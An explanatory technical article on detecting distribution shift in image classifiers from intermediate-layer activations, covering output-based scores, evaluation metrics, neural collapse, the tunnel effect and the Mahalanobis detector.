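# Detecting distribution shift from the intermediate layers of deep networks

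## What does it mean to detect distribution shift from hidden layers?

An image classifier trained on a fixed set of labelled pictures assigns one of its known classes to every picture it receives, including pictures that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising such inputs, so that a system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*: a food classifier that receives a selfie, and a driving system that meets a scene absent from its training data and should hand control to the driver.

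A classifier's confidence is an unreliable warning of distribution shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the training data.

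A hidden-layer detector compares the values that an input produces in a layer deep inside the network with the values that the training data produced in that layer. Many detectors still work from the final output instead, as Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and others use the layer just before it.

### One image, from pixels to answer

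A deep network is a chain of functions, its layers, in which the output of each is the input of the next. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the layers as f₁ to f_L and the state of the network after layer l as

a_l = (f_l ∘ … ∘ f₁)(x),

which means: run the input x through the first l layers and stop. The numbers in a_l are the activations of that layer.

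One example is the small residual network (ResNet) that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) describes for 32×32 colour images. A picture enters as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. The first layers are convolutional, which means they slide small 3×3 filters across the picture and record how strongly each filter's pattern is present at every position. Each filter produces one grid of activations, called a feature map or channel. The early layers have 16 channels of 32×32 positions, so each of these layers holds 16,384 activations. Later layers have 32 channels of 16×16 positions, and then 64 channels of 8×8.

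Near the end, an operation called global average pooling replaces each of the 64 maps with its mean. (Two maps with the same mean can have very different peaks, a detail that pooling throws away, as Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Catalyst*.) The resulting vector of 64 numbers forms the penultimate layer, the last hidden one. The output layer turns it into ten logits, one raw score per class, by taking ten different weighted sums. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

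p(class y) = exp(logit of y) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes.

Because these probabilities always add up to 1, the classifier has no way of answering "none of these".

The intermediate layers of a network are those between the input image and the logits, and what each one encodes depends on its depth. According to Guglielmo and Masana, early layers encode edges and simple textures, while later layers combine these into object parts and categories. This difference matters because an input can be unusual in more than one way.

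### Kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The distribution covers both the images and their labels, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats changes in the images and changes in the labels as separate kinds of shift.

A semantic shift is a change in what the inputs show. Guglielmo and Masana give the example of a network trained on cats and mice that is then shown a dog. None of the network's possible answers is correct, so the only good response is to reject the input.

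In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the labels that a given input should receive, does not. For example, a pedestrian seen at night should still be labeled a pedestrian. The shift can be less visible in medical images. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among the factors that can differ between hospitals without changing the diagnosis.

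Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift should count as OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) exclude it in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, because a good classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. Guglielmo and Masana count it as well. Work on hidden layers needs this wider definition because a layer that detects edges may react to blur whether or not the blur should be flagged.

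Benchmarks also sort OOD data by how closely they resemble the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, photographs of apples and bottles from the related set CIFAR-100 are near-OOD, and pictures of house numbers are far-OOD. The first edition of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) based the division on the kind of shift. Near-OOD sets differed from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also looked obviously different. With a thousand varied classes, it is hard to say which unknown objects are "near", so for classifiers of that kind Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD data on those benchmarks are therefore harder to detect by construction, and a report that they are harder reflects how the sets were grouped.

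### Scores computed from the output

An OOD score is a number computed for an input and compared with a threshold. Hidden-layer detectors are usually evaluated against two scores based on the logits.

The older method is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It rejects an input if the probability of the predicted class is low. They said that this probability is misleading as a measure of confidence, but argued that it still tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and a detector needs only that difference.

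The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. For an input x,

E(x) = −T · log( sum of exp(logit / T) over all classes ),

where T, the temperature, is a constant that is usually 1. Large logits give a strongly negative energy. Training pushes energy down on the training data, so low energy suggests an ID input and high energy an OOD one.

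An imaginary classifier has three classes (cat, dog and horse), T = 1, and two thresholds for accepting an input, a maximum softmax probability above 0.90 or an energy below −6. The logits are invented.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Maximum softmax | Energy | Accepted by softmax? | Accepted by energy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | −8.00 | yes | yes |
| Bicycle (OOD) | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | −2.68 | no | no |
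| House number (OOD) | 5, −1, −2 | 0.997 | −5.00 | yes | no |
| Fox (OOD) | 2, 9, 1 | 0.999 | −9.00 | yes | yes |

The bicycle is easy to detect because no class stands out. Energy improves on softmax confidence for the house number. The house number's logits are each 3 lower than the cat's, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives both images the same probabilities. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, so it can separate the two. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image have similar softmax confidences (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

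Both scores rate the fox as more normal than the real cat, because the network gave the fox a larger logit for "dog" than it gave the cat for "cat". Adjusting the thresholds doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects the fox also rejects the cat. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a fundamental weakness of all logit-based scores, which cannot detect an OOD input that produces confident logits. If anything separates the fox from the dogs in the training set, it must be found somewhere other than the logits.

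### The post-hoc recipe

Most hidden-layer detectors are post-hoc, meaning that engineers add them to a trained network without changing its weights. Adding one therefore can't reduce classification accuracy, and the network doesn't need retraining. Almost all of these detectors follow the same basic procedure.

To detect distribution shift from a hidden layer, we first run the training images through the network and summarise their activations in that layer, for instance by the mean activation vector of each class. When a new input arrives, we compute how far its activations in the same layer are from this summary. If the distance exceeds a threshold, we call the input out-of-distribution (OOD).

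Suppose that one channel in a middle layer responds to a texture found in fur. Its activation, averaged over positions, has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across the training images of dogs. The fox produces 1.9, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a detector with a threshold of 3 standard deviations rejects the fox whatever its logits are. But such a channel may not exist, or the designer of the detector may pick a different layer.

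Methods differ mainly in how they summarise the training activations and how they measure an input's departure from that summary. Karmacharya and colleagues translate the activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, and compute the similarity between an input's features and the average features of each ID class. Nearest-neighbour detectors keep the training vectors and measure the input's distance to the k-th closest. Others use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in units of the data's spread. Many of these methods use only the penultimate layer, but some recent works, including *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), use layers from shallow to deep.

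The threshold should be set using ID data alone, since nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will turn up. Liu and colleagues set theirs so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs. Researchers have sometimes used OOD data to tune a detector's other settings. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an influential early paper, tuned two of them on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset used in its evaluation. Zhang and colleagues now require that the OOD images used for tuning share no classes with the OOD test images.

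### Measuring a detector

Two figures recur in nearly every paper, and a small count is enough to explain both. Suppose that a detector computes a departure score for 100 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs, with higher scores meaning more unusual:

- ID inputs: 80 score 1, 15 score 3, and 5 score 5.
- OOD inputs: 30 score 2, and 70 score 4.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If the detector accepts scores up to 3, it accepts 80 + 15 = 95 of the ID inputs. It also accepts the 30 OOD inputs that score 2, so FPR95 is 30%.

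AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a more unusual score than a randomly chosen ID input. With 100 inputs of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs. The 30 OOD inputs with a score of 2 each have a more unusual score than 80 ID inputs, which gives 2,400 correctly ordered pairs. The 70 with a score of 4 each have a more unusual score than 95 ID inputs, which gives another 6,650. AUROC is therefore 9,050 / 10,000 = 90.5%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50% on average.

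FPR95 and AUROC don't always change together. If the 30 accepted OOD inputs had scored 0 instead of 2, FPR95 would still be 30%, but AUROC would drop to 66.5% because those inputs would look more normal than every ID input. In Liu and colleagues' results on pictures of textures, energy was better than softmax on FPR95 (52.79% versus 59.28%) but worse on AUROC (85.22% versus 88.50%).

FPR95 is also easy to misread because its value depends on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. For the detector in the count above, that figure is 20%. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive.

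Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in deployment. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, the detector above catches 7 of them and raises about 500 false alarms.

### The datasets that recur

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of 32×32 colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each set has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers. LSUN contains scenes, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses its 10,000 test images in 10 classes as an OOD set. *Average of Pruning* (2023) describes TinyImageNet as a 200-class subset of ImageNet, reduced to 64×64 pixels. Researchers crop or shrink LSUN and TinyImageNet images to match CIFAR's image size. Zhang and colleagues exclude the shrunken versions from their benchmark because visible artefacts make detection trivial.

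ImageNet-1K, the standard large-scale training set, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Textures has 5,640 images of 47 kinds of surface pattern, such as stripes. It serves as an OOD set for both CIFAR and ImageNet, but it is flawed for ImageNet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 of its images in *In or Out?* and found that about a quarter showed an object from an ImageNet class. The striped images, for example, often showed zebras. A detector that correctly accepts these images as in-distribution is scored as wrong. In response, they built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes absent from ImageNet-1K, and checked each image by eye. ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), covers covariate shift by applying 15 corruptions, such as blur and noise, to ImageNet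 pictures at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

On these data, the two output-based scores provide a baseline that varies considerably with the task. The AUROC values below come from Zhang and colleagues' 2023 comparison.

| Training data and network | OOD group | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | near | 88.03% | 87.58% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | far | 90.73% | 91.21% |
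| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | near | 76.02% | 75.89% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | far | 85.23% | 89.47% |

Energy has a clear advantage only on far-OOD data for ImageNet. Both scores misorder roughly one pair in four on near-OOD data for ImageNet, where a better signal from inside the network would help most.

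## Why can a hidden layer reveal a shift that the output conceals?

A score computed from the logits can't recover information that the network discarded before producing them. That is why neither the softmax score nor the energy score could reject the fox in the earlier example, and it is the main theoretical reason for looking at hidden layers. A hidden layer therefore holds at least as much evidence of a shift as the logits do, but research is mixed on whether a practical detector can find that evidence.

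### Later layers cannot add information

Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so two images that produce identical activations a_l in layer l must also produce identical activations in every later layer, identical logits and identical output-based scores. The reverse isn't true. Two images can differ in layer l and become identical later, for example because a ReLU unit turns both −1 and −50 into zero. (Residual networks have shortcuts that carry activations around some layers, so a "layer" here has to mean a whole block, including its shortcut.)

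Information theory has a general version of this result, called the data processing inequality. Let S be the fact that we want to know, namely whether an input is ID or OOD. Then

I(S; a_{l+1}) ≤ I(S; a_l),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the activations reduce our uncertainty about S. It follows that the best possible detector for layer l is at least as good as the best possible detector for the logits. A detector with access to layer l could always run the remaining layers and compute the logits itself.

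The inequality doesn't determine how much information is lost, and measuring the loss is hard. In a network without randomness, the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer can be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing layers. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by using networks with continuous dropout, which applies random noise to the activations, and proves that mutual information is always finite in such networks.

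We still have good reason to expect the output to lose substantial information. The usual training loss depends only on the logits and the correct label, so if the colour of a dog's collar doesn't help to tell dogs from cats, the network can discard it without increasing the training loss. Keeping it can even do harm by making the logits noisier.

### Directions that the output layer ignores

Take a tiny network whose last hidden layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and whose output layer computes two logits:

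logits = (2h₁, −2h₁).

One input produces the hidden vector (1, 0) and another produces (1, 9). Both get the logits (2, −2), so any score computed from the logits alone is the same for both, including the maximum softmax probability (0.982) and the energy (−2.02). Suppose h₂ had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training data. The second input is then 9 standard deviations from the mean, and a detector that uses h₂ can easily reject it.

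Ordinary training can produce an output layer like this. If h₂ varies independently of the class, it only adds noise to the logits, so training reduces its weight. If h₂ hardly varies in the training data, it does little to distinguish the classes, and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) pushes its weight towards zero.

The same thing happens in larger networks. The output layer computes the logits Wa + b, where a is the vector of penultimate activations, W is a weight matrix with one row per class, and b is a constant vector. If Wv = 0 for some vector v, adding any multiple of v to the activations leaves the logits unchanged. When d, the number of activations, is larger than C, the number of classes, there are at least d − C independent directions like this. The small ResNet described earlier has 64 penultimate activations and 10 classes, so at least 54 independent directions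 have no effect on its logits. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has 2,048 activations and 1,000 classes, so it has at least 1,048 such directions. A ResNet-34 has only 512 activations, so with 1,000 classes every direction may change the logits, although some may change them very little.

This algebra doesn't guarantee that OOD inputs will be unusual in the ignored directions, but Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) provide evidence that they often are in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* They wanted to explain why an OOD score proposed by Lee and colleagues in 2018 detected OOD inputs very well. The score is based on the Mahalanobis distance between an input's activations and the nearest class mean. Its success was puzzling because it treats every class as a cloud of points with the same shape, which describes real activations poorly.

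Kamoi and Kobayashi took the 512 penultimate activations of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary, ordered from the most variation to the least. In these terms, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

Δ² = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the input's departure from the mean along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along it. Division by λᵢ gives great weight to directions in which the training data barely vary. A departure of 1 along a direction with variance 1 adds 1 to the total, while a departure of only 0.1 along a direction with variance 0.0001 adds 100.

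They then split the directions into the first 9, which explained about 70% of the variance, and the remaining 503. For each group, they measured how well a simple classifier could recognise the CIFAR-10 classes and how well the Mahalanobis distance could detect house numbers from SVHN.

| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 88.09% |
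| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 94.05% |

The directions that were nearly useless for classification, though better than the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten classes, were enough to match the full detector's performance. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the detector subtracted the nearest class mean before the analysis and the classifier didn't. But a simpler detector, with a single mean for all the training data and no class information, reached 93.94% from directions 10 to 512.

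If the distance uses information that softmax ignores, it should make different mistakes from a softmax score, and combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with ODIN, a refined softmax score, and with distances taken from several layers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data for tuning and LSUN for testing, ODIN reached an AUROC of 81.1%, their distance 88.1%, and the combination 96.9%. But for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the combination reached only 56.4%, compared with 76.7% for the distance alone.

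The experiment with the split directions is fairly strong evidence that a detector can use information that the output layer discards. However, it covers only one network and one OOD set, house numbers, which look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs. All the activations came from the penultimate layer, so the experiment supports looking one layer before the logits but doesn't show that earlier layers would help.

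### Edges early, objects late

One such argument is that different layers encode different things. The standard view of image classifiers, described earlier, is that early layers detect edges and later layers detect objects. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) say it is generally accepted that early layers learn features useful for many tasks, while deeper layers specialise in the training task. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that the semantic content of activations varies significantly from layer to layer.

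This hierarchy suggests that covariate shift should be easiest to detect in early layers. Blur weakens edges, so channels that respond to edges should have unusually low activations. Later layers may remove the difference, because the correct label for a blurred dog is still "dog". The more robust the classifier is to blur, the less evidence of blur should reach its logits.

Semantic shift should show up in later layers. A fox has fur, ears and a snout, and each of its edges could belong to a dog. The combination of these features makes the fox unusual, and only the later layers combine parts into objects. A detector that looks at average edge activations in an early layer is therefore unlikely to reject it.

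Both predictions depend on assumptions that may fail. If a network performs poorly on blurred images, a small difference in the early layers can grow through the later ones, which may then reveal the blur more clearly. Semantic and covariate shifts also tend to occur together. The house numbers in SVHN differ from photographs of animals in content, colour and texture, so a high AUROC on SVHN doesn't show which difference the detector found. Guglielmo and Masana argue that intermediate layers are often more informative than logits for OOD detection, but they too expect the results to depend on whether the shift is semantic or covariate.

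### How late layers compress their inputs

Two lines of research describe what late layers discard. The first concerns neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears in the last hidden layer when training continues long after the network has learned to classify its training images correctly. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

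- The activations of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means lie at equal distances from the overall mean and as far from one another as possible. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- Classification becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

Complete collapse requires very long training, but according to *MahaVar* (2026), researchers have consistently seen the trend towards it earlier in training, across a range of architectures and tasks.

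The first property matters most for detection. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) separates the variation in a layer's activations into variation between classes, which is signal for a classifier, and variation within a class, which is noise. Blur in a photo of a dog is noise by this definition, even though it is the signal a blur detector needs.

If the training images collapse into tight clusters, new ID images should too, given enough training data. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a bound on the gap between the within-class variance of the training data and that of the distribution they come from. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images in the class. The theorem doesn't cover OOD images, which may land inside the clusters or far from them.

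*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that collapse also occurs in intermediate layers but is weaker there. If the last hidden layer has placed the fox in the dog cluster, an earlier layer may still separate it from the dogs.

The second line of research concerns the tunnel effect. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on small images and attached a linear probe to each layer. The probe is a simple classifier that uses only that layer's activations, so its accuracy shows how easily the classes can be separated there. Probe accuracy reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7 in a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, and by layer 20 in a 34-layer ResNet.

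They called the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The tunnel adds little to accuracy, but it compresses the activations heavily. By its end, the activations vary appreciably in only about as many directions as there are classes. The split appears early in training and then persists. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) applies this finding by detecting the transition during training and removing the layers after it.

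The compression makes unfamiliar data harder to classify. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell in the layers after it. The tunnel had discarded differences that were irrelevant to CIFAR-10 but useful for telling the new classes apart.

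The effect isn't universal. Harun, Lee and colleagues trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes to measure what affects it. Their main measure is the share of the best layer's accuracy on new classes that the penultimate layer keeps. This share was below 80% in 39 of the networks, which they call a strong tunnel, and 4 networks had practically no tunnel. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average share from 64% to 78%. More classes and larger images also helped. In one comparison of otherwise identical networks, the tunnel began at layer 9 with 32×32 images and at layer 13 with 224×224 images.

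They also examined widely used networks trained on ImageNet-1K and found a tunnel only in ResNet-50. If hidden-layer detectors benefit from undoing late compression, they should help more on CIFAR than on ImageNet. Even the ImageNet results may depend on the network, and the comparison of softmax and energy above used ResNet-50.

### Compression can also help a detector

Late layers can compress new classes together and still be good at OOD detection. The probes in these experiments had to distinguish new classes from one another, whereas a detector has to distinguish new classes from old ones. If a late layer sent apples and bottles to the same point, far from every CIFAR-10 class, a detector could easily reject both even though a probe could not tell them apart.

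Harun, Gallardo and Kanan found that stronger collapse tends to go with better detection. Across several layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, collapse had a correlation of 0.77 with OOD detection and −0.60 with the ability to recognise new classes. They then designed networks with an encoder trained to resist collapse, followed by a projector built to encourage it. For VGG17, the projector detected OOD inputs better, with an FPR95 of 65.10% compared with 87.62% for the encoder, averaged over eight OOD datasets. However, probes trained on the new classes had a higher error on the projector, 66.36% compared with 41.85% on the encoder.

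The main detection score was energy, however, which depends on how strongly the activations support the known classes, and this support naturally becomes clearer in later layers. Energy doesn't change when the activations shift in a direction that the classifier ignores, so the experiment doesn't show how well a distance-based detector would do in the encoder. Even the better-performing part of the network had an FPR95 of 65.10%, so it still accepted about two in three OOD images.

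Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, found the same trade-off in a different way. They trained networks whose logits were small at the start, which has the same effect as training with a high softmax temperature. These networks compressed their activations much more than ordinary ones. Under neural collapse, the logits of a 100-class network should vary in 99 independent directions. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes used all 99, but the version with small initial logits used only 27.

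In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the same change raised the AUROC of a detector based on neural collapse from 77.75% to 87.53% against CIFAR-100. It also made probe accuracy on unfamiliar data fall further between the best layer and the last, by a relative 54% instead of 29%. The improvement in detection looks less impressive given that plain softmax confidence reached 88.03% on near-OOD data in the benchmark results above, although the training procedures and test sets differed.

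Compression therefore harms detection when it moves OOD inputs into the clusters of the known classes, as with the fox, and helps when it tightens those clusters but leaves the OOD inputs outside. We can't determine from theory alone how often each happens.

### Classifying under shift is a different task

The best-known recent evidence for intermediate layers comes from classification. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze the weights of trained networks and trained a linear classifier on the activations of each intermediate layer. They compared the best of these with a new classifier trained on the penultimate layer. Their nine datasets covered several kinds of shift, including noise, changes of style, and changes in how common different groups of images are.

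Gains were largest when the mix of groups changed. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, some groups, such as blond men, are rare. The usual measure is accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. With new classifiers trained only on ID data, Uselis and Oh raised this accuracy from 56.0% using the penultimate layer to 82.0% using the best intermediate layer. On Waterbirds, a similar dataset, it rose from 79.4% to 87.1%. Gains were smaller for corrupted images, at 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, and below 1 point on two harder variants of ImageNet. Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using OOD validation data, which the designer of a detector wouldn't normally have.

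Their explanation for the gains is awkward for hidden-layer detection. They defined the sensitivity of a layer as

|1 − (mean squared distance from training to test points) / (mean squared distance among training points)|,

computed within one group. If the mean squared distance is 10 among the training points and 13 from training to test points, the sensitivity is 0.3. For rare groups, intermediate layers had much lower sensitivity than the penultimate layer, and Uselis and Oh report similar results for corrupted images. A layer whose activations hardly change under a shift is a good basis for classification, but it gives a detector very little to work with.

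The finding is inconclusive. A change in the mix of groups doesn't change what blond men look like, so the training and test images within that group should be alike. The penultimate layer may separate them because the network has memorised the few examples it was trained on, a possibility that Uselis and Oh raise. Their measure also uses ordinary squared distance, which depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, the directions with little variance were more useful for detection, and a shift along these would barely affect an ordinary distance.

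### From available information to a working detector

A layer that retains more information about the input is not necessarily better for detecting a shift. Raw pixels contain more information than any layer, but comparing them is not the best way to detect a fox. Activations in the first layers, which retain the most information of any layer, share some of the same problems.

One of them is size. An early layer of the small ResNet has 16,384 activations, compared with 64 in the penultimate layer. A full Mahalanobis distance requires estimating 2,080 variances and covariances for the penultimate layer and about 134 million for the early layer, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images from which to estimate them.

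Even with perfect estimates, a large change in one activation can be hard to detect when the distance combines many activations. Suppose that all d activations are independent and normally distributed. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID input then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). An input with a single activation 9 standard deviations from its mean, like h₂ in the example above, scores about 80 higher than average. With 64 activations, the standard deviation of the score is 11.3, so the input scores about 7 standard deviations above the mean. With 16,384 activations, the standard deviation is 181, and the same input scores less than half a standard deviation above the mean. Real activations are correlated, which makes the problem less severe, but a large change in one place can still be hard to detect from the total distance.

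Much of the variation in early layers is also harmless. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left changes many activations but not the class. And because early layers don't sort images by class, they have no compact dog cluster to compare the fox with. Later layers lose information, but they put what remains into a form that simple detectors can use.

Some direct evidence supports this. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that most of the image models they tested detected OOD inputs best near the final layer. However, the researchers scored early layers through an output stage trained for the last layer.

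Only experiments can show whether hidden layers help in practice. In a fair test, a hidden-layer score should beat softmax and energy scores on the same network and OOD images. To justify using earlier layers, it should also beat the same kind of score computed from the penultimate layer, since that layer already contains the directions that the logits ignore. Semantic and covariate shifts need separate test sets because the feature hierarchy predicts different results for them.

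Researchers should choose the layer using only ID data, because trying every layer on the test set and reporting the best one will usually show some improvement by luck. The tests should include networks trained on large images with many classes, where the tunnel effect is often weak or absent. They should also include ID images that vary in ordinary ways, such as in position and lighting, since a detector that rejects every slightly darker photograph of a dog would be of little use.

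## How is one layer's activity scored as usual or unusual?

### Reducing each feature map to one number

An early layer of the small ResNet produces 16,384 activations, too many for most scores to handle, so detectors usually shrink a layer before scoring it. The standard method is average pooling, which the network itself applies near its end. Pooling replaces each of the layer's 16 channels of 32×32 positions with its mean, so the covariance matrix has 136 distinct entries instead of about 134 million. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) pooled every layer they scored this way, citing computational efficiency.

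The mean measures how strongly a pattern is present across the whole picture, but not where it is. This is often helpful, because the means hardly change when the dog moves slightly within the picture. However, averaging also hides peaks. A map with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and a map with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 both have a mean of 1, although the first suggests an even texture and the second a single sharp detail.

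One remedy is to also take each map's standard deviation, which is 0 for the first map and 1.73 for the second. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* because they expected the maps to contain useful information that the mean drops. The gain may be small. In *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021) compared the two statistics on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Means gave an AUROC of 95.4%, standard deviations 95.3%, and both together 95.6%.

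A detector can also skip pooling. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) describes one for segmentation networks, which label every part of an image. It compares the activation vector at each position with a library of vectors from the training images, so it can show where in the image the unfamiliar object is. This requires a separate search of the library for every position.

### The Mahalanobis detector

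After pooling, each image is a vector a with one entry per channel. Lee and colleagues summarise the training vectors of a layer by one mean per class, μ_c, and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. To compute Σ, they subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class and then measure how the remainders vary together. The score of an input is

M(x) = max over classes c of −(a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c),

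which is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A score near zero is normal, and a very negative one suggests an OOD input.

Suppose a layer has two channels with variances of 4 and 0.25 and no covariance, and the nearest class mean is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary, while the second is four standard deviations away.

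Why use one covariance matrix for all classes? Lee and colleagues justify it with a link to softmax. If the activations of every class follow a Gaussian distribution (the multivariate bell curve) with the same covariance, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class c proportional to

exp(μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹a − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c),

where β_c is the share of class c in the data. The term that is quadratic in a is the same for every class, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax over weighted sums of the activations, exactly the form that the output layer has. They concluded that the activations of a trained softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians.

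The argument only works in one direction, because other distributions can produce the same softmax. As further support, they classified test images by the nearest class mean, measured by Mahalanobis distance, and matched the accuracy of the softmax output. This suggests that the class means are well placed, but it is weak evidence about the outer edges of each class, where a detector has to draw its boundary.

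Two additions complete the method. The first is input perturbation, borrowed in modified form from ODIN. The detector finds the nearest class, computes how the score would change if each pixel changed, and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓM(x)).

It then scores the altered image x̂. Every image becomes somewhat more normal by this measure, so the step helps only if ID images gain more than OOD images do. Lee and colleagues found that ID images did gain more, and they chose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

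The second addition is to score the other layers too. The detector computes a score M_l at the end of each block l of the network, using that block's own class means and covariance, and combines the scores in the weighted sum Σ α_l M_l. Logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, sets the weights α_l from examples of ID and OOD images. A layer that doesn't help separate the two should get a weight near zero.

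### What each part contributed

Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house-number images as the OOD data. The table shows the percentage of OOD images each detector caught while accepting 95% of ID images (100% minus FPR95).

| Detector | OOD images caught |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.47% |
| ODIN | 86.55% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 54.51% |
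| Mahalanobis, last features, with perturbation | 92.26% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.45% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers, with perturbation | 96.42% |

The rise from 54.51% to 91.45% is weaker evidence for intermediate layers than it seems, because perturbation alone brought the last features to 92.26%. Once perturbation was in place, the other layers added about 4 percentage points, which still more than halved the share of missed images, from 7.74% to 3.58%.

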